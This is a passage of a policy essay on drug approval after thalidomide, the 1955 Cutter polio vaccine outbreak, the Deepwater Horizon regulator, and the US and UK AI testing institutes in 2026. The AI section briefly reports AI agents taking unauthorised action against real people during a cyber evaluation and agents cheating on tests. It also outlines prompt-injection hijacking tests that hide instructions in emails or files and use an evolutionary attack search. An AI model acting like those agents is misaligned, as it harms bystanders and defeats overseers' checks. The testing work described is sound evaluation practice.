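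The law replaced a mix of older rules. *Rechtsgutachten Staatshaftungsfragen Duogynon*, a legal opinion by the law professor Wolfgang Voit for the German health ministry, describes a wartime decree of 1943 that prohibited new manufactured medicines unless the authorities made an exception. The decree was still formally in force when thalidomide went on sale in 1957 under the name Contergan, but it evidently did not keep the drug off the market. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the decree void in January 1959. The states could prohibit trade in a medicine only after establishing that it was dangerous. The Federal Health Office, founded in 1952, worked mainly on medical research and statistics.

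The 1961 law gave that Office a register of branded medicines, and a manufacturer could not sell a new one until the Office had registered it. If the medicine contained a substance whose effects were not generally known, the manufacturer had to attach a report on the pharmacological and medical tests, listing the side effects and the testers' names. The Office checked that the report was there. If the papers were complete, it had to register the medicine, even if it thought the medicine useless or dangerous, and it could not remove a medicine from the register for harm discovered later. Members of the parliamentary health committee had intended this because they wanted the manufacturer to be clearly responsible.

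On 30 November 1961, three days after Grünenthal withdrew Contergan, experts at a hearing said they suspected that Duogynon, a hormone product that the company Schering sold as a pregnancy test, could cause malformations. The Office held talks with Schering during 1962, and in August it registered an injectable version. Voit concludes that the Office had no legal ground to refuse, because a suspicion was not a defect in the paperwork. Whether the drug did any harm is still disputed. In Britain, where it was called Primodos, it was one of the old drugs that stayed in use without review after the Medicines Act.

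The Bundestag, the federal parliament, debated the lessons of Contergan in October 1962, and the proposals recorded in Deutscher Bundestag's *44. Sitzung* (1962) were modest. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, wanted every new substance to be prescription-only at first. Their speaker, Dr Hubert, also wanted doctors to report their experience with new drugs to a central office, which she believed would have exposed Contergan much earlier. The health minister, Elisabeth Schwarzhaupt, doubted that a prescription rule would have made much difference, because respected scientists had recommended the drug and doctors had prescribed it. She preferred to let the Office demand proof of adequate testing and refuse registration without it. Both speakers insisted that the manufacturer should remain responsible, and neither proposed that officials should decide whether a drug was safe enough to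 sell.

Schwarzhaupt's plan became law in June 1964. The Office could now turn down an application if the testing was inadequate, but it could not run tests itself. According to a 1974 legal dissertation cited by Voit, the Office still had to register a drug if the company had done the proper tests, even if they showed that the drug was dangerous. It could then only alert the states, which needed proof of danger before they could stop the sale.

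### From registration to approval

Officials in Bonn drafted a stronger law in March 1971. It would have let the Office refuse a drug whose documents pointed to unacceptable harm, but the draft lapsed when the Bundestag was dissolved in 1972. The Christian Democrats, by then in opposition, introduced their own drug safety bill, which the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht des Ausschusses für Jugend, Familie und Gesundheit* (1976) lists alongside the government's. The government published a new draft in December 1973. According to Simon's *Das 2. Arzneimittelgesetz*, both houses passed the final law unanimously in 1976, and it took effect on 1 January 1978.

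The new law replaced registration with approval, which was conditional on quality, efficacy and safety. Much of the reasoning in the explanatory notes to Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung des Arzneimittelrechts* (1975) dated from after 1962. A European directive of January 1965 had committed member states to approving medicines before sale, and the bill implemented it. The drafters also drew on the criminal trial over Contergan. The old ban on harmful medicines seemed to require scientific proof of cause, which prosecutors could hardly ever supply, so the drafters extended the ban to medicines under well-founded suspicion of causing harm. They also proposed a compensation fund, paid for by the drug companies, for victims who could not prove that anyone was at fault.

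The government estimated that the Federal Health Office, which had 78 posts for this work, would need 216 to carry out the mandate, including 59 more scientists. It needed 26 of the new posts in 1975 and the rest between 1976 and 1978. A separate Institute for Medicines opened within the Office in July 1975, a year before the law passed. West Germany therefore built some capacity before the mandate, but only after the government had decided to legislate.

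### How much the comparison can prove

The main dates fit the idea that a country with a drug approval agency is safer and acts faster. *Risiken und Nebenwirkungen von Arzneimitteln* gives the date of the German withdrawal.

| | United States | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide withdrawn | March 1962 (application only; never on sale) | December 1961 | 27 November 1961 |
| First body to review new drugs | FDA, from 1938 | Committee on Safety of Drugs, from January 1964 | Federal Health Office; paperwork from October 1961, adequacy of tests from June 1964 |
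| First binding approval duty | 1938, by default after a waiting period; express approval from 1962 | September 1971, under the Act of 1968 | January 1978, under the law of 1976 |

Kirk attributes the American escape to stricter legislation, a central agency and the care of the responsible reviewer. Timing also helped, because Kelsey could point to reports of nerve damage, while a German reviewer in 1957, when Contergan went on sale, could have objected only to the weakness of the company's studies. That might have been enough to delay the drug, but it is far from certain. Sweden also fits the theory poorly, since a Swedish company sold thalidomide even though the Scandinavian countries had put the authorisation of medicines under state control decades earlier.

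The difference in speed is also less impressive than it looks, because Congress in 1962 was only amending an existing system of review, whereas Britain and West Germany had to decide whether the state should judge medicines at all. It might be better to compare them with the United States before 1938, when Congress took five years to reach the same decision, and did so only after a disaster.

The countries with fewer victims acted sooner, so public suffering alone does not explain why a country passed a strong law. The United States had the fewest victims and acted first, Britain had several hundred survivors and came second, and West Germany had the most victims and came last.

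Industry influence explains more, but not everything. West Germany had the second largest drug industry in the world and a government that held it in high regard. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* notes that British governments of the 1950s had avoided controls on the cost of drugs because they valued the industry's exports. But the American drug industry was the largest of all, and it failed to block stricter regulation in 1962. Legal tradition probably mattered at least as much in West Germany, where the states enforced drug law and both main parties wanted responsibility to stay with the manufacturer. As long as politicians held that view, a better laboratory at the Federal Health Office would have gone unused.

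Party politics had a clearer effect in Britain than in West Germany. The Conservatives chose the voluntary scheme, which Labour had opposed and later replaced. The West German parties differed less. The Social Democrats had asked for more in 1962, but after they began leading the government in 1969, they still needed seven years to pass a law, which in the end nobody voted against.

The Dunlop committee probably postponed the British statute by a few years. The government had justified the committee as a stopgap while it prepared a law, and once the committee was working well, ministers could let other bills go first, as Robinson's answer of 1966 suggests. Linstead's dissent looks sound on this point. The committee's success also gave people an argument against having a statute at all. *The Spectator* called the voluntary scheme a "roaring success" in 1970 and mocked the committees and organisation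 charts that were about to replace it. Hartley and Maynard (1982) still discussed going back to a voluntary scheme, in a study published by the industry-linked Office of Health Economics.

But West Germany had no such committee and waited even longer. Its weak register may have reduced the pressure for reform in the same way, since the government could point to the changes of 1964, but it protected patients much less in the meantime. British patients had expert review of new drugs from 1964, seven years before the law required it. If the realistic alternative in 1963 was a statute in, say, 1965, the voluntary committee delayed legal protection in Britain by some years. If the alternative was the German approach, the committee was the better choice, and it gave the Medicines Act a working staff from the first day.

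## Polio vaccine in 1955 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010, when the overseer shared the blame

After the elixir and thalidomide disasters, the FDA could present itself as the public's protector because it had approved neither drug. In two other disasters, the federal overseer had approved what failed. In April 1955 the Laboratory of Biologics Control released polio vaccine that contained live virus. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department's regulator of offshore drilling, had approved the plans for the oil well that blew out beneath the rig *Deepwater Horizon* in 2010. The laboratory helped correct its tests in about a month and became a larger division, whereas the Interior Department abolished MMS in less than two months.

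### Licensing the Salk vaccine

The Laboratory of Biologics Control had inherited the Hygienic Laboratory's duties under the 1902 law on serums and vaccines. It began preparing for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine nearly two years before the vaccine went on sale, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). In July 1953 its chief, William Workman, went to Toronto to see how to grow the virus in bulk. That December he helped draft manufacturing standards for the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that backed the vaccine and was planning a large trial on children.

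Vaccine for the trial had to pass safety tests in the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories. In March 1954, two of the first six lots failed in the government laboratory, and two more failed the manufacturer's tests, which indicated live virus. The Foundation's advisers postponed the trial by four weeks. Later lots passed, and the number of children paralysed during the trial was not unusual.

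However, the Foundation wanted the vaccine in the trial to be uniform, so it used only lots from the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories of California had made lots that passed the tests, but no child in the trial received them.

On 12 April 1955 Thomas Francis, who had analysed the trial, announced that it had succeeded. Outside experts met that day and unanimously recommended licensing, and the government licensed six companies the same day. It could act this quickly because the companies had been sending in samples and protocols, the records of how they had made and tested each lot, since January. The laboratory already had 40 protocols, and by the end of the next day it had released thirteen lots, four of them Cutter's.

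The laboratory relied on the protocols for most lots, as it normally did with vaccines. It had finished testing about half of them for live virus in tissue cultures, and had completed monkey tests on only six. The early preparation allowed a quick decision, but the laboratory checked the commercial lots less thoroughly than it had the trial lots.

### The outbreak

On 25 April the Public Health Service heard of a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after receiving Cutter vaccine. By the next evening it knew of five more suspected cases in California. On 27 April the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company alerted all its distributors within an hour.

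By late May the Public Health Service had counted 69 cases of polio, 59 of them paralytic, among about 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine. That was 17 cases per 100,000, compared with fewer than one per 100,000 for the other four companies whose vaccine was in use. Another 35 people had fallen ill after vaccinated children in their households infected them.

Later totals vary. DocsTeach, a teaching site with documents from the National Archives, estimates that the contaminated vaccine infected 200,000 people, paralysed around 164 and killed ten. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* says that 120,000 children received live virus, 70,000 developed mild polio, 200 became permanently disabled and ten died. Roos, writing for History.com, gives eleven deaths. Infection counts are the least certain because most people who catch polio have few or no symptoms.

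### Why the tests missed live virus

Manufacturers made the vaccine by soaking poliovirus in formaldehyde until it could no longer infect anyone. Salk believed the formaldehyde killed the same proportion of the remaining virus in each period. If so, the amount of live virus after time *t* would be N₀e^(−kt), where N₀ is the starting amount and *k* is the rate of killing. The logarithm of that amount would fall in a straight line, so a manufacturer could measure the live virus over the first few days, extend the line, and work out when the whole batch should contain less than one live particle.

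Nobody could check this prediction directly. At a later trial over Cutter's vaccine, Time reported, Salk conceded that after the first few days too little live virus might remain to detect, though he insisted that it kept dying at the same rate. In Cutter's vaccine, according to Roos, clumps of protein had shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. The protected virus would die more slowly, so the true line would flatten out at levels too low to measure. The companies' full records later showed that tissue cultures quite often still detected live virus after the process should have been complete.

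The final safety tests therefore had to find very small amounts of virus in a large volume of vaccine. If a batch contained one live particle per litre, scattered at random, a test of half a litre would miss the virus with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent. Yet at one cubic centimetre per injection, about 400 of every 400,000 children would receive a live particle. The monkey test added to the risk because it was less sensitive than tissue culture.

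The laboratory also had a misleading picture of the manufacturers' performance, because the protocols covered only the lots that a company wanted to sell, not those it had thrown away. A company that keeps having to discard contaminated lots probably doesn't have its process under control. Failing to ask for the missing records was perhaps the laboratory's least excusable mistake, since asking would have taken little effort and the failures of March 1954 had given it a good reason to do so.

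According to Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's history *The Cutter Incident*, Offit traces the outbreak to several causes, including the testing scheme and a process that manufacturers did not completely understand. Time reported that federal investigators also blamed inadequate inactivation and "fundamental weaknesses" in the Public Health Service's safety tests. Cutter's publicists called this a complete vindication. A court later ordered the company to pay compensation without finding it negligent.

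### Correcting the tests

The first task was to establish that the vaccine had caused the cases, since some vaccinated children would have caught polio anyway. On 28 April the Public Health Service set up a surveillance unit in Atlanta, and sixteen virus laboratories joined the investigation. The evidence against Cutter was strong:

- Among children vaccinated in the Foundation's clinics, Cutter's vaccine was followed by 35 cases, where the rates of previous years predicted about five.
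- In 43 of 55 paralytic cases with complete records, paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection. Monkeys injected with live virus had shown a similar pattern.
- Cases appeared in Idaho, where almost no other polio was occurring at the time.

On 5 and 6 May, outside scientists obtained the manufacturers' full records, including those of failed lots. Scheele then recommended suspending all vaccinations until teams had visited the factories. By 26 May the government had revised its requirements. Companies now had to take samples uniformly and run more tests at two critical points in manufacture, including a tissue-culture test on vaccine from the final containers.

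Salk doubted that some of the tougher rules were necessary, saying that he could produce safe vaccine every time and that the other manufacturers could too. But the director of NIH had told Scheele in mid-May that two manufacturers, after a long run of good lots, were having trouble getting consistent results, which suggests that the problem was not confined to Cutter.

The laboratory deserves only part of the credit for the correction. University virologists gave much of the advice, and the surveillance unit assembled the evidence on cases. The laboratory contributed its samples, its records and its control over the release of each lot. It stopped clearing new lots on 30 April and decided what the companies had to do before it would start again. The 1902 act allowed all this, so the Public Health Service did not have to wait for Congress.

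In June the laboratory became the Division of Biologics Standards, a separate part of NIH with more staff and better facilities. It sent a scientist to each of the six manufacturers. The government also decided to turn the testing requirements, which had been voluntary, into binding regulations. The division wanted to find out how reliable the companies' tests were, for instance how long a technician had to watch a tissue culture before calling it clear. It did not plan to spend much effort repeating the tests.

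The delay still left children unprotected. According to Time, 6.5 million had received the vaccine when the federal report on Cutter came out, instead of the 20 million planned.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982, after a commission found that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in oil and gas royalties. MMS leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue. It also approved drilling plans, inspected rigs and enforced safety rules.

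On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well, which BP was drilling under 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, blew out. The explosion killed eleven workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. MMS had approved BP's exploration plan, its drilling permit and several changes to the well's design.

In January 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama had appointed, concluded that the disaster was preventable. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, its contractor Halliburton and the rig's owner, Transocean. It also blamed the Minerals Management Service (MMS), whose duty to develop offshore oil conflicted with its duty to keep drilling safe. Politicians wanted revenue and companies wanted quick permits, and both pushed the agency towards production. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*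 quotes the Commission's view that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation.

Carrigan, a scholar of regulation, doubts part of this explanation in *Reform in Real Time*. He points out that the revenue staff worked in Colorado and the drilling regulators near the Gulf, and that the two groups barely managed to share data. Before 2010, Congress had complained mostly about uncollected royalties. His argument is less convincing about leasing, because the people who leased the seabed and those who regulated drilling worked closely together in the same programme.

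MMS also lacked expertise. Producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet increased from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, and the number of inspectors did not keep pace. The Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps* reported that inspectors learned mainly on the job, from guidance written between 1984 and 1991. A later inspector general's report, summarised in SEJ's *Report Finds Oil-Drilling Inspectors in Disarray*, found that inspectors had no official procedures for some of their most crucial decisions. At a 2010 U.S. House hearing, the chairman said officials had let companies decide how to comply with the rules, which put the companies "on the honor system".

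Yet MMS knew of some useful reforms. Under several administrations it had tried to make companies adopt a documented system for managing safety risks, including those of their contractors. According to the National Commission, industry opposition blocked the rule until after the disaster. MMS had also proposed that companies report more accidents, but the White House budget office accepted the companies' objections about cost. Congress paid little attention. Carrigan found that 22 of the hearings where MMS testified from 1982 to 1995 dealt substantially with offshore regulation. From 1996 to 2009 only one hearing dealt substantially with regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land.

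Much of the technical help after the blowout came from outside the agency. Chevron tested the type of cement used in the well, and the Commission called those tests critical to its investigation. The Energy Department's laboratories helped diagnose the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well.

### The break-up and the new rules

On 19 May 2010, with oil still flowing, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. He abolished the agency on 18 June, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, and a temporary bureau took over most of its work. The revenue office became separate that October, and the leasing and safety bureaus followed a year later.

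A scandal had already damaged the agency's reputation. In 2008 investigators found that employees of a small revenue programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two had been in sexual relationships with industry contacts. According to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, the Commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses helped cause the blowout. But the scandal made it very hard to argue that the agency deserved more power.

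The break-up changed less than it appeared to. A 2012 government audit cited by Carrigan found that the leasing and safety bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and an official said staff could "walk down the hall" to settle problems. The Commission had wanted a safety agency with real independence inside the department, but ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that its co-chairs complained that the reorganised units all still answered to the same senior official.

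The new safety rules were more substantial. In June 2010 the department told companies to have independent experts check their blowout preventers. A court struck down that notice because the department had skipped the required public comment, but by then the department had issued an emergency regulation with many of the same requirements. Another rule that October finally made companies adopt safety management systems. The rule turned a voluntary practice of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, into a legal requirement, according to Harvard EELP's *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* (2020). A broader 2016 rule on blowout preventers and well control incorporated ten industry standards.

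Even this weak agency had a proposal ready when the politics changed. It had worked on the idea with the petroleum institute since the early 1990s and had started drafting a rule in 2006. But its successor still depended on the industry for much of the technical content.

### Why no drilling safety law followed

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed a bill on oil spills that it had been debating for years. In 2010, the existing proposals mostly addressed a different problem. Carrigan lists several earlier bills to reorganise MMS, but nearly all were meant to improve royalty collection or coordination with other agencies, and none would have broken up the agency. In July 2010 the House passed a bill that would have written a similar break-up into law, but Congress never enacted a comprehensive statute on drilling safety.

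Attention to the Deepwater Horizon spill faded quickly. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* together ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August coverage was approaching its usual level. A month after the explosion, Gallup found that Americans put the environment ahead of energy production by 16 percentage points. By March 2011 they favoured energy production by nine points.

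Carrigan thinks the mostly symbolic break-up was useful because it satisfied the demand for action without committing the country to a policy that people would soon stop wanting. But his polls were about energy and the environment in general, and people who want more offshore oil can still want a competent inspector to check the well.

Because the reorganisation was not set in statute, a later Secretary could undo it by order. On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* reunited the leasing and safety bureaus, leaving the revenue office separate and the safety regulations in force. In the order, the department argues that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed companies' operational failures and not the structure of MMS. This is accurate about the immediate causes but leaves out the Commission's conclusion that the structure of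 oversight needed fundamental reform.

The oil industry mostly welcomed the merger (Offshore, *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*). Democrats and environmental groups said it reversed key reforms (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior Democrats had already asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August the new agency's acting director announced that he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

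### Competence, independence and prior approval

| | Polio vaccine, 1955 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What the body had approved | Six manufacturers and 40 lots of vaccine | BP's exploration plan, drilling permit and design changes |
| Who explained the failure | Public Health Service staff and outside scientists | A presidential commission and other inquiries, with help from Chevron and federal laboratories |
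| Source of the new rules | The government's review of the manufacturers' records | Inquiries, a blocked MMS proposal and industry standards |
| What happened to the body | It became a larger, separate division | The department divided it into three |

Both bodies had approved what failed, so prior approval alone does not explain why only one of them gained from the crisis. It did give people reason to doubt that either could judge its own work fairly. The Public Health Service handled this doubt better, bringing in outside scientists within days, and its investigators criticised the Service's own tests. The Interior Department and the Coast Guard investigated the blowout jointly and found no evidence that MMS's regulations had caused it. The bureau that replaced MMS had written the part of their report on the well. WRI's *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its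 Own Responsibility* (2011) objected to the finding about the regulations.

Technical competence helped in 1955 because the Public Health Service could identify fairly soon what was wrong with the tests and introduce better ones. MMS knew that companies managed risk badly, but it had too few experts to question a deepwater well design with confidence. ENR reported that in the Commission's investigation, co-chair Bob Graham found regulators "consistently outmatched".

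The vaccine laboratory and MMS differed less in independence than they first appear to. MMS collected money from oil, while the laboratory collected none from vaccine sales, but the laboratory had worked closely with Salk and the manufacturers for two years. Salk even joined the committee that advised on vaccine safety after the outbreak. Such close contact, which CAISI also has with AI developers, is often the only way to learn how a new technology works. It becomes more dangerous when the testers also have a reason to want the product approved.

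Circumstances also helped the laboratory. Most of the harm came from one company's vaccine, which the company could recall in a few days, and parents still wanted protection from polio. The Deepwater Horizon well leaked for almost three months while critics accused President Obama of reacting too slowly, so he had more reason to make a visible change. We can't tell from two cases how much of the difference came from the agencies and how much from the disasters.

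In both cases, the government could not easily do without the staff it already had. The Foundation and the manufacturers might have agreed on better tests without the vaccine laboratory, but only the laboratory had the legal power to hold back all six companies' vaccine until they did. MMS's expertise was easier to replace because the industry had written many of the standards, but the government kept most of the agency's staff because it still needed people to review permits and inspect rigs.

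## AI testing institutes before the incidents of 2026

By the spring of 2026 the United States and Britain each had an institute for voluntary testing of advanced AI models. AI developers agreed only to let the institutes test their models and could decide for themselves how to respond to the results, whereas the drug companies had promised to abide by the Dunlop committee's decisions.

### Origins and agreements

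Britain and the United States both set up AI testing institutes in 2023. The British institute grew out of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, which helped it win their trust. The American institute, now called CAISI, followed an executive order by President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which is not a regulator.

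On 29 August 2024, nine months after its founding, CAISI announced its first agreements with developers, under which OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after their release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the parties would also study together how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding.

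In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. NIST (2025) described its new role as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then gave it seventeen tasks, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. According to NIST, CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit these instructions and announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Transformer's sources said that CAISI had nevertheless gone on testing leading models much as it did under Biden.

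### Money, staff and output

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the congressional instructions, which set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research but only a maximum for CAISI's share. Egan and colleagues note that the institute may have received about $6 million in 2024, when the budget documents indicated $10 million.

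Comparisons with Britain vary because CAISI had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, on top of its $10 million budget for the year. *Transformer* counted half the loan, for a total of $15 million, and put the British institute's funding at almost six times as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, left out the loan and put the British institute's funding at about eight times CAISI's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its budget to AI testing as Britain does. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

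CAISI's exact staff size is harder to establish. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for all of the agency's AI work, including CAISI, and requests 34 more to expand CAISI.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Funding, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million, including half the loan | About $88 million |
| Staff | Six small teams | More than three times as many |
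| Developers giving early access | OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements of May 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft |
| Typical public output | Evaluations of Chinese models, draft guidelines, research on AI agents | Evaluations of leading models, a report on trends, free testing software |
| Power over developers | None | None |

The two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations before CAISI was renamed. After that, most of the model evaluations on NIST's list of CAISI publications were of Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones and found that DeepSeek's cost more to use, were more vulnerable to certain attacks and repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. That model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download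 the numbers that determine its behaviour, so CAISI does not need the developer's permission to test such a model or publish the results.

The British institute was more visible in testing American models. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other countries asked to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). *Transformer* found that the safety documents for Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British testers and none by CAISI. This measure is rough, since developers choose what to list and CAISI may report a finding in confidence, but it is consistent with the difference in money and staff.

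The British institute also had better connections. Its chief technology officer advised the prime minister on AI, and it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which could act on the institute's findings.

### Testing an unreleased model

One of CAISI's methods tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent, a model that can use software and act for its user. The attacker hides instructions in an email or file that the agent may read while working, and the hijacking succeeds if the agent follows them. NIST (2026) describes CAISI's methods in enough detail to follow a test of an unreleased model from start to finish.

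The developer first gives CAISI access under its memorandum. It also waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid the testers from jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards).

The testers then need somewhere safe to run the agent, because they can't try it on a real person's inbox. CAISI built a replica of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. The replica has to be well isolated. UK AISI, the British institute, disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

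Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks makes it look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. CAISI's automated system therefore uses an evolutionary search. It tries a set of attacks, keeps those that come closest to working, varies them and tries again. This measures how much effort it takes to break the model, which CAISI can compare across models.

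Raw scores still need checking. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or because a question was faulty, and it may pass by brute force or cheating. CAISI has published research on agents that cheat on tests. The Institute for Progress explains that evaluators must read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out what happened. They must also experiment with the software around the model, since a better set-up can reveal abilities that a simple test misses.

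Test results also vary by chance. Suppose an attack succeeds in 50 of 100 independent trials. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points, so the true success rate could plausibly be from 40 to 60 per cent. Halving that range takes four times as many trials, and a developer waiting to release a model may not allow the time. The British institute has published a tool that saves effort by running more trials where the result is uncertain and stopping where it is already precise enough.

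Finally, somebody has to decide whether the test result matters, which for cyberattacks or biological weapons may require secret information that neither the developer nor CAISI's own staff have. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce on national security testing, which NIST (2024) expected to grow. By March 2026 its members included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments responsible for energy, defence and homeland security. CAISI briefs officials and gives its results in confidence to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

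### The slowest parts to build

Hiring is slow, and a crisis would not necessarily speed it up. Many AI experts own shares or options in AI companies, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) explains that federal conflict-of-interest rules make short government jobs unattractive to them. They may have to sell their holdings and accept limits on their later work. Security clearance rules on drug use can exclude others, and agencies have few people to handle the hiring. Pay is another obstacle. Egan and colleagues found that OpenAI was offering its evaluation staff $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. NIST's budget request budgeted about $144,000 or $169,000 for each new CAISI scientist.

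Good tests also take time to design, and they probably need major changes more often than the Institute for Progress expects. It thinks that most of the design work comes at the start, since a finished test can run for many years before it needs such changes. On one set of doctoral-level science questions cited by Egan and colleagues, however, OpenAI's best model scored 36 per cent in 2023, 77 per cent in 2024 and 85 per cent in 2025. Once every leading model scores near the top, a test can no longer show which is more capable. An institute that stopped working between crises would soon have obsolete tests and no recent results to compare a new model with.

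Secure computing may take longest to set up. For some evaluations, testers need a copy of the model itself, which a hostile government would have good reason to steal. The Federation of American Scientists wants a facility that could withstand such an attack. According to estimates cited in its plan, 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, whereas Meta trained one of its models on 16,000. But according to the plan, neither existing data centres nor the AI companies are secure enough, so the builders would first have to do new research. Construction would begin a year or more after the government decided to go ahead. In March 2026 NIST was still planning a workshop as the first step towards a standard for secure AI data centres.

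### The case for readiness

Egan and colleagues want the government to be able to see new AI capabilities coming, change policy quickly, and contain the damage when something goes wrong. They assign CAISI mainly to the first task. Once a leading American model can do something dangerous, they argue, cheaper and freely available models can usually do it soon afterwards. Early testing therefore gives officials time to strengthen computer networks or defences against biological weapons.

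This is a good reason to test models early, even if no incident ever occurs. Egan and colleagues recommend other measures for responding to an incident, such as joint exercises with companies, updated instructions from the federal cybersecurity agency, and a review afterwards. CAISI's experts would be useful in most of these but would not run them.

Egan and colleagues also argue that preparation would protect the AI industry from public panic. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than thirty years, although the American accident killed nobody. They fear that one serious AI incident could have a similar effect. The example supports their argument less than it seems to, because the United States already had a nuclear regulator with expert staff and legal powers in 1979. If that regulator could not keep the public's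 confidence, a small institute with no powers is unlikely to do better.

The FAS plan is much closer to the ambitious claim that CAISI is valuable mainly because it is ready for an incident. It proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with a separate emergency directorate and 80 to 150 technical staff. Its director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials and issue warnings like those for terrorism. The plan would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Egan and colleagues, who did not ask for an emergency directorate, thought $59.2 million a year would be enough.

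CAISI+ would still depend on the companies' cooperation in an emergency. The plan would extend the voluntary agreements to cover emergency access to models, but a company whose model had just done serious harm would be facing lawsuits. Egan and colleagues mention that even before any disaster, a leading developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for fear of liability and regulation. FAS asks the White House to study whether CAISI+ would need subpoena power, as in air accident investigations, or a legal right to test models.

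The release of Mythos in April 2026 gave the Institute for Progress a new argument for readiness. It points out that the White House had to put together a taskforce in a hurry, and that the agency defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. It blames a lack of capacity and estimates that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. However, CAISI had existed for more than two years by then, so the government already had somebody able to test the model, but the infrastructure agency lacked access to it. More money would have bought more testing but would not by itself have obliged anyone to share a model or act on the results.

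### Everyday purposes

An institute can also justify its budget by its work in ordinary years. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that the American and British testers had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. These findings are among the clearest benefits on record, because the companies learned of the flaws from testers rather than attackers.

CAISI has also drafted guidelines for making automated evaluations valid and repeatable, and published papers on the statistics of testing and on monitoring models after release. Its request for advice on securing AI agents drew about 400 responses. A law that required testing would need agreed methods, and CAISI may be ahead of the Hygienic Laboratory in developing them, since the laboratory completed its reference serum only after it had become a regulator.

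CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models help officials judge how far China is behind the United States in AI and whether those models are safe to use. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI for USAi, a platform for federal agencies. An agency can refuse to buy a poor AI product without any new law, so CAISI's findings may affect federal purchasing more than developers' decisions about releasing models.

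The administration hardly mentions preparing for an incident in its case for CAISI. In its budget submission, NIST asked for an extra $16 million, including $11 million for rapid testing. It proposed to measure success by the number of published reports on leading models, eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

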